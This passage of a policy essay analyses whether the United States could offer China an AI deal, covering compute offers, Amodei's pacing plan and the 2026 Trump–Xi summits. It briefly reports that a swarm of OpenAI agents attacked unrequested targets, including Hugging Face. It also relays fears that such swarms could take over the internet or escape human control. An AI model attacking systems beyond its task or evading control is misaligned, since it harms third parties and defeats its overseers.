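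The rival may also refuse because the leader is ahead. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China won't accept a deal to slow AI development that keeps it permanently in second place. Salib wants Washington to get a mutual deal by threatening to throttle China's progress. Moscow rejected the American missile freeze of 1964 for the same reason. A leader can answer this objection by offering a path to equality, but it then has to give up part of the lead it was counting on for leverage.

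### Waiting for parity

Equals have less reason to fear that an agreement will freeze them in an inferior position. If their relative power has also stopped shifting, the reason Powell gives for bargaining failures no longer applies. SALT I supports this view, because the Soviets were willing to negotiate only once they had almost caught up.

But SALT I did nothing to stop MIRVs. In AI, parity may never come, and a leader that waits for Chinese models to catch up might wait for years while both countries' models grow more dangerous.

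Another problem in Gan's model is that equals have less time to react when one of them cheats. Suppose both countries pause and the follower, six months behind, secretly resumes work. It would need 12 months to reach the leader's level if it resumed at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it resumed after a year, and 5.7 months after two years, because both countries keep adding chips. The longer the pause lasts, the faster inspectors have to detect cheating to give the leader a useful warning. With the costs and benefits Gan assumes, the inspections cost more than the pause is worth after about 19 months. Halving their cost extends this to almost 32 months.

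A follower with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months from the start, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If the countries were exactly equal, a cheater would be ahead at once, so an agreement could hold only if a small lead were of little use. Gan chose the model's costs and benefits for illustration and doesn't present the dates as forecasts. It is still plausible that a close follower is harder to deter, since it has less catching up to do in secret.

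An offer can also come too early. If an AI race is dangerous enough, a country that catches its rival cheating may prefer staying paused to racing again. Its threat to resume is then not believable, so inspections can't deter cheating. In Gan's most dangerous scenario, an agreement becomes workable only after six months of safety research has made a race more survivable.

### Offering compute instead of a lead in models

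The United States could base its offer on chips, since IFP puts the American advantage over China in computing power at about ten to one. Chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, and nobody can copy them quickly. Handing them over would also fit a remedy Fearon describes, in which a country gives away some sources of its power to reassure a rival. European powers that gained territory were sometimes expected to let others make compensating gains. A leader could release chips in instalments, as long as the other side kept to the agreement.

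The timetable is much less tight. If China is making significant numbers of its own chips by January 2032, as the AI Futures Project thinks possible, the leader would have to make its offer by July 2028, 42 months earlier. In its Plan A, the group assumes it would take about ten years for anyone to build up compute that inspectors can't track.

The objection to offering chips is that China needs them to catch up. Washington can't easily take them back once it has delivered them, and Gan's figures suggest that a smaller gap in compute would give Washington much less warning of a breakout. Withholding chips is also risky because it gives China more reason to build its own chip industry, much as the Soviets found their own uranium in the 1940s. The leader has years instead of months to make an offer based on compute, but still has to make it before the rival finds another source.

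### The temptation to use the lead

A leader that expects to lose its advantage may be tempted to use it instead of trading it. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains that such a leader may attack while it can, because any guarantee from its rising rival would be worthless.

Fearon doubts that this motive often causes a war by itself. He thinks it more often makes leaders willing to run risks in a crisis. Powell's condition also suggests why an open attack on a nuclear power is unlikely. If a war would destroy half or more of everything at stake, no shift in power is large enough to make attacking worthwhile. Sabotage would destroy far less, so a much smaller shift could make it attractive. In 1948, when British and American officers thought the monopoly still had years to run, they planned to contaminate the calcium for Soviet reactors.

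The follower may also be tempted if it expects the leader to pull away. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's theory to the period before one country builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race could make the balance of power uncertain and raise fears that it was shifting. Such fears can be dangerous even if they are wrong.

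In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They see two difficulties. A penalty that would restrain the United States today might be trivial compared with what it could gain from overwhelming power, and a future government might have different intentions. They doubt that any of the measures they consider would completely reassure a rival that was certain the United States was about to gain such power and meant to use it.

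The case for restraint is stronger while the rival is still unsure whether such power is possible, whether the United States will get it and what Washington would do with it. A modest commitment might then be enough to keep the rival from acting. If the rival expects to catch up, the commitment need only last until it does.

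## Proposals and talks in the autumn of 2026

By early December 2026, neither the United States nor China had offered to share its best AI or to limit how capable it becomes. The two governments agreed in September to start a dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. In November their presidents discussed guardrails but published none. The most detailed proposal for limits came from Dario Amodei, whose company, Anthropic, would have to obey them. He proposed slowing American AI only as long as that didn't let China pull ahead.

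### Amodei's plan

In July, 1,171 employees of the leading companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, because none existed. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

*What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Four days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to improve its models more slowly.

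Amodei gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

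1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access, much like an employee's, so they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need their governments' help with the legal obstacles.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify that everyone complies.

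Companies would keep training models under this plan, but would take enough time to make them safe.

Amodei ranked possible agreements with China by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He thought a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, was the most feasible. An agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI that develops improved versions of itself would be hardest. He argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up relatively little strategic advantage.

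According to Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, Amodei also argues that the democracies can slow down without China only by the amount of their lead, because slowing by more could let Chinese developers pull ahead.

This rule is hard to reconcile with his hopes for pacing. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. But the American lead is about seven months, so to gain a year without falling behind, the United States would need China to slow by at least five months. To gain two years, it would need China to slow by at least 17 months.

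Even without an agreement, China would slow somewhat if it lost American help. But if it lost all that help, the United States could stay ahead through a two-year delay only if less than 29 percent of Chinese progress was homegrown. A one-year delay would allow twice that share. In May, Anthropic described a lead of 12 to 24 months as possible by 2028. That lead would cover the whole delay, but the United States doesn't have it yet.

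The heads of rival companies answered within hours. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that he agreed about the need to pace the frontier. He also promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators, and said it did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed work. None of the three replies that Mok quotes mentions China or how long an American slowdown could last.

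Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. He agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. A limit on everyone's speed could also protect the leading company, so Anthropic's rivals have reason to be suspicious even if Amodei is sincere.

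### American reactions

President Trump responded with a series of social media posts declaring that whoever wins AI, wins. House Speaker Mike Johnson said on 15 September that a moratorium on AI development would make the United States lose its competitive edge over China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to hold the companies accountable for what they made, but stressed the importance of staying ahead of China. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) cites Reuters for Johnson's and Bessent's remarks.

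Trump's slogan implies that AI is a threshold capability, with a winner and a finishing line. Johnson seems to assume that the lead is too short to survive any pause. If China kept going at full speed, a one-year pause would erase the lead, but a six-month pause would leave the United States slightly ahead. In any case, Amodei hadn't proposed a moratorium.

Leavy argues in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026) that a country can win the race either by reaching superintelligence first or by publishing the open-weight models that everyone else builds on. He thinks Amodei's plan would hurt the United States in both, because nobody can inspect or withdraw an open-weight model in the way Amodei wants. Leavy says China is already ahead in open models. Users downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models three billion times in six months.

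If he is right that adoption matters most, the American lead of several months in closed models is worth less than the US government thinks. But although widespread use of Qwen gives China commercial influence, it wouldn't help China match an American model's ability to break into computer networks.

In *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, Hal Brands takes a position between Amodei's critics and supporters. He argues that the United States has room to slow down but must make a serious effort to ensure that China shows restraint too. His argument assumes that the US lead is large enough to risk losing some of it. Parrack also thinks the United States has room to slow down, mainly because of its advantage in computing power.

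Two days before Amodei's essay, the Center for American Progress, another Washington think tank, published *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). In it, Adam Conner and two colleagues recommended that the two governments use the September dialogue to define urgent safety concerns and share AI research. The governments could begin this work however long the lead was, although sharing research might shorten the lead if it also helped developers build more capable models.

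### Does a lead of months matter?

Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without explaining it. A country can lead in test scores, hacking, robotics or factories without leading in all of them, and a company can release the best model one month and lose first place the next. He argues that a lead matters if it lets one country do something to the other that the other can't counter.

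He gives the example of Chinese AI that could attack American weapons and infrastructure while American systems could neither stop the attack nor recover from it. Such a lead would matter even if it lasted only a few months. A few months' lead in models would make little difference with the AI-driven drones that Amodei worries about, because a country also needs minerals, factories, trained engineers and military units to use them.

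This is a good objection to treating the general lead as a measure of power, but a weaker one to acting on particular abilities, because Bauschard's own example shows how a short lead in hacking could be dangerous. Negotiators would therefore do better to name a particular ability in an offer than to bargain over who is ahead in AI.

Bauschard also warns that a large American lead could make China think it was running out of time to act. He cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine. The report warned that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AI as capable as people, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became lasting. In bargaining theory, rapid shifts in power raise the risk of conflict for the same reason.

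### How Chinese commentators read the slowdown

On 14 September, the Chinese Foreign Ministry replied to the American debate. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that all countries should promote open and inclusive AI development, and that fear-mongering and "vicious competition" would hamper efforts to govern AI. He did not say how far apart the two countries were.

Two days later the *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper, published Qi's report with harsher comments from Chinese experts. The telecoms analyst Ma Jihua said that American companies were nervous because Chinese models had improved fast, and that they hoped to stop their rivals from narrowing the gap. He predicted that no company would really slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade called the talk of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies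 whose huge investments hadn't given them an overwhelming edge.

The time that Chinese developers need to match an American record has hardly changed since late 2024. Ma and Li, however, assume that the American lead is small and shrinking, so that a slowdown now would preserve an advantage the United States is about to lose. To support this view, Qi cites Stanford's AI Index, which put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent.

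Still, Amodei gave Chinese readers reasons for suspicion. In the same essay, he called for tighter controls on chip exports to China and a crackdown on distillation. Both measures would slow China without its consent, while he asked American companies to slow down only as much as their lead allowed.

An agreement that slowed both countries equally could also favour the leader. Suppose China is seven months behind and both countries halve their speed. The difference in ability would stay the same, but China would need 14 months instead of seven to reach the level the United States has today. Amodei compares a speed limit to the Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers and left each country its deterrent, but the Soviet Union accepted such a cap only once it had nearly caught up.

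A speed limit on self-improving AI would work differently at first, because it would slow only a country whose companies would otherwise exceed it. METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before suggests that American companies would reach the limit first. If Chinese companies were still below it, they could keep their pace and gain on the Americans. The proposal therefore favours China more than Ma's reading suggests, at least until Chinese companies automate their own research.

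### The September summit

Trump received President Xi Jinping at the White House on 24 September. According to Xinhua's *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-US ties* (2026), Xi said the two countries competed in AI but had even more reasons to cooperate. He wanted them to use their strengths "rather than guard against each other" and to keep AI under human control. Trump stressed that it was important to keep talking about AI.

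The White House published the results in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the passage on AI. The two countries set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and planned to hold the next exchange by November. They also agreed to create a channel for AI incidents and to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", instead of "artificial intelligence".

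Both governments announced the incident channel and agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). CBS reported no major breakthroughs. Analysts still valued the new working groups because the groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

Bessent had pushed for the channel in talks the weekend before the summit. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents were serious enough to report or what each government would have to tell the other. An escaped swarm of agents could harm both countries, so the channel could be useful however long the lead was, and it required no concession from the leading country.

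### Part 2 of Amodei's plan

In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned his general plan into an outline for American legislation, based on five principles:

- requirements for companies to assess the risks of their models
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators
- speed limits to prevent AI from taking over its own improvement completely
- pacing the frontier

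The fourth principle matters most for the American lead. In September, Amodei had called a speed limit the hardest thing to agree on with China, and now he wanted Congress to impose one at home. If Congress did so before China accepted a similar limit, American companies could lose part of their lead, and Washington would have given up a concession it might have traded. A law could avoid this by taking effect only once China accepted a comparable limit, but Washington would then have to persuade China first.

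Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by then. Amodei noted that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a recent government document, called for similar steps across the whole industry. He also welcomed the incident channel with China.

He restated his third step as seeking coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". That would exclude American chips from any deal, though they are the advantage Washington could use in bargaining for the longest time. He called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believed authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first.

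### The talks in Shenzhen

Official Chinese writing on AI grew more alarmed that month. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026) quotes Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calling this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

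The essay is a sign that some Chinese leaders may worry about the same danger as Amodei. A government that fears losing control of AI has a reason to want limits even while it is behind. But an essay in a party journal doesn't commit the government to accepting them.

On 16 November, three days before the presidents met again, the US Commerce Department tightened the controls on advanced chips. It also extended them to chips in foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power.

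Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned there that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi again called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they had agreed on "minimum guardrails". Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump had spoken of joint guardrails without giving details.

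Bessent was more specific the next day, telling CNBC that both presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first spoke of "any military decisions", but later in the interview referred only to major military operations. Requiring human involvement in every decision would rule out many autonomous weapons, while requiring it only in major operations would still allow most of them.

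Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that this agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

| Meeting | Reported result | Basis | Still undefined |
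|---|---|---|---|
| September | Dialogue on AI risks and benefits | White House fact sheet | what it should produce |
| September | Channel for AI incidents | White House fact sheet; both governments announced it | which incidents, what each side must report |
| November | Guardrails for AI | Trump's remarks and press reports | what they are |
| November | Humans involved in military decisions made with AI | Bessent's interview | whether it covers all decisions or only major operations |

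Bessent insisted that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition. In the same interview, he said American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. He also thought China was probably many years behind in making its own chips, which would give Washington years to offer it American ones.

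### Whether anything amounts to an offer

Nothing the two governments agreed on would limit what either country's AI can do. The military understanding, if it exists as Bessent described it, would restrict how armies use AI. The dialogue and the incident channel would give the governments somewhere to make and discuss an offer. The UN commission served that purpose in 1946. It was set up in January, almost five months before Baruch presented a plan to it.

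Chinese companies share a great deal of capability by publishing their models' weights, but they ask for no American restraint in return, and China isn't the leader. Amodei's speed limit is the American proposal closest to an offer to restrict the leader's own capability. He can commit Anthropic to it, but only the American government can offer it to China, and the government hasn't done so.

Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reported on 7 December that Amodei would support a pause if it were a verifiable global freeze that included China, and that he warned against the United States delaying alone. This is compatible with his view in November that a pause was infeasible, if he doubts that anyone can meet the condition soon. The AI Futures Project estimates that developing the necessary verification would take one to two years, which would put the start of such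 a freeze between December 2027 and December 2028.

That would be later than the danger he described in September. He expected agents able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, or between March and September 2027. If an American company had them first and China was seven months behind, a Chinese company would have them between October 2027 and April 2028. Even a quick deal would need about ten weeks of negotiation and, optimistically, 12 months to get new checks working. Washington should therefore have made its offer in early August 2026 to have the checks working by the earlier date, and has until about 1 February 2027 to have them working by the later one.

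The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, which would be their third meeting in twelve weeks. Eisenhower's 1958 offer led to a pause in nuclear testing in less than twelve weeks, but he had said exactly what the United States would stop doing and when.
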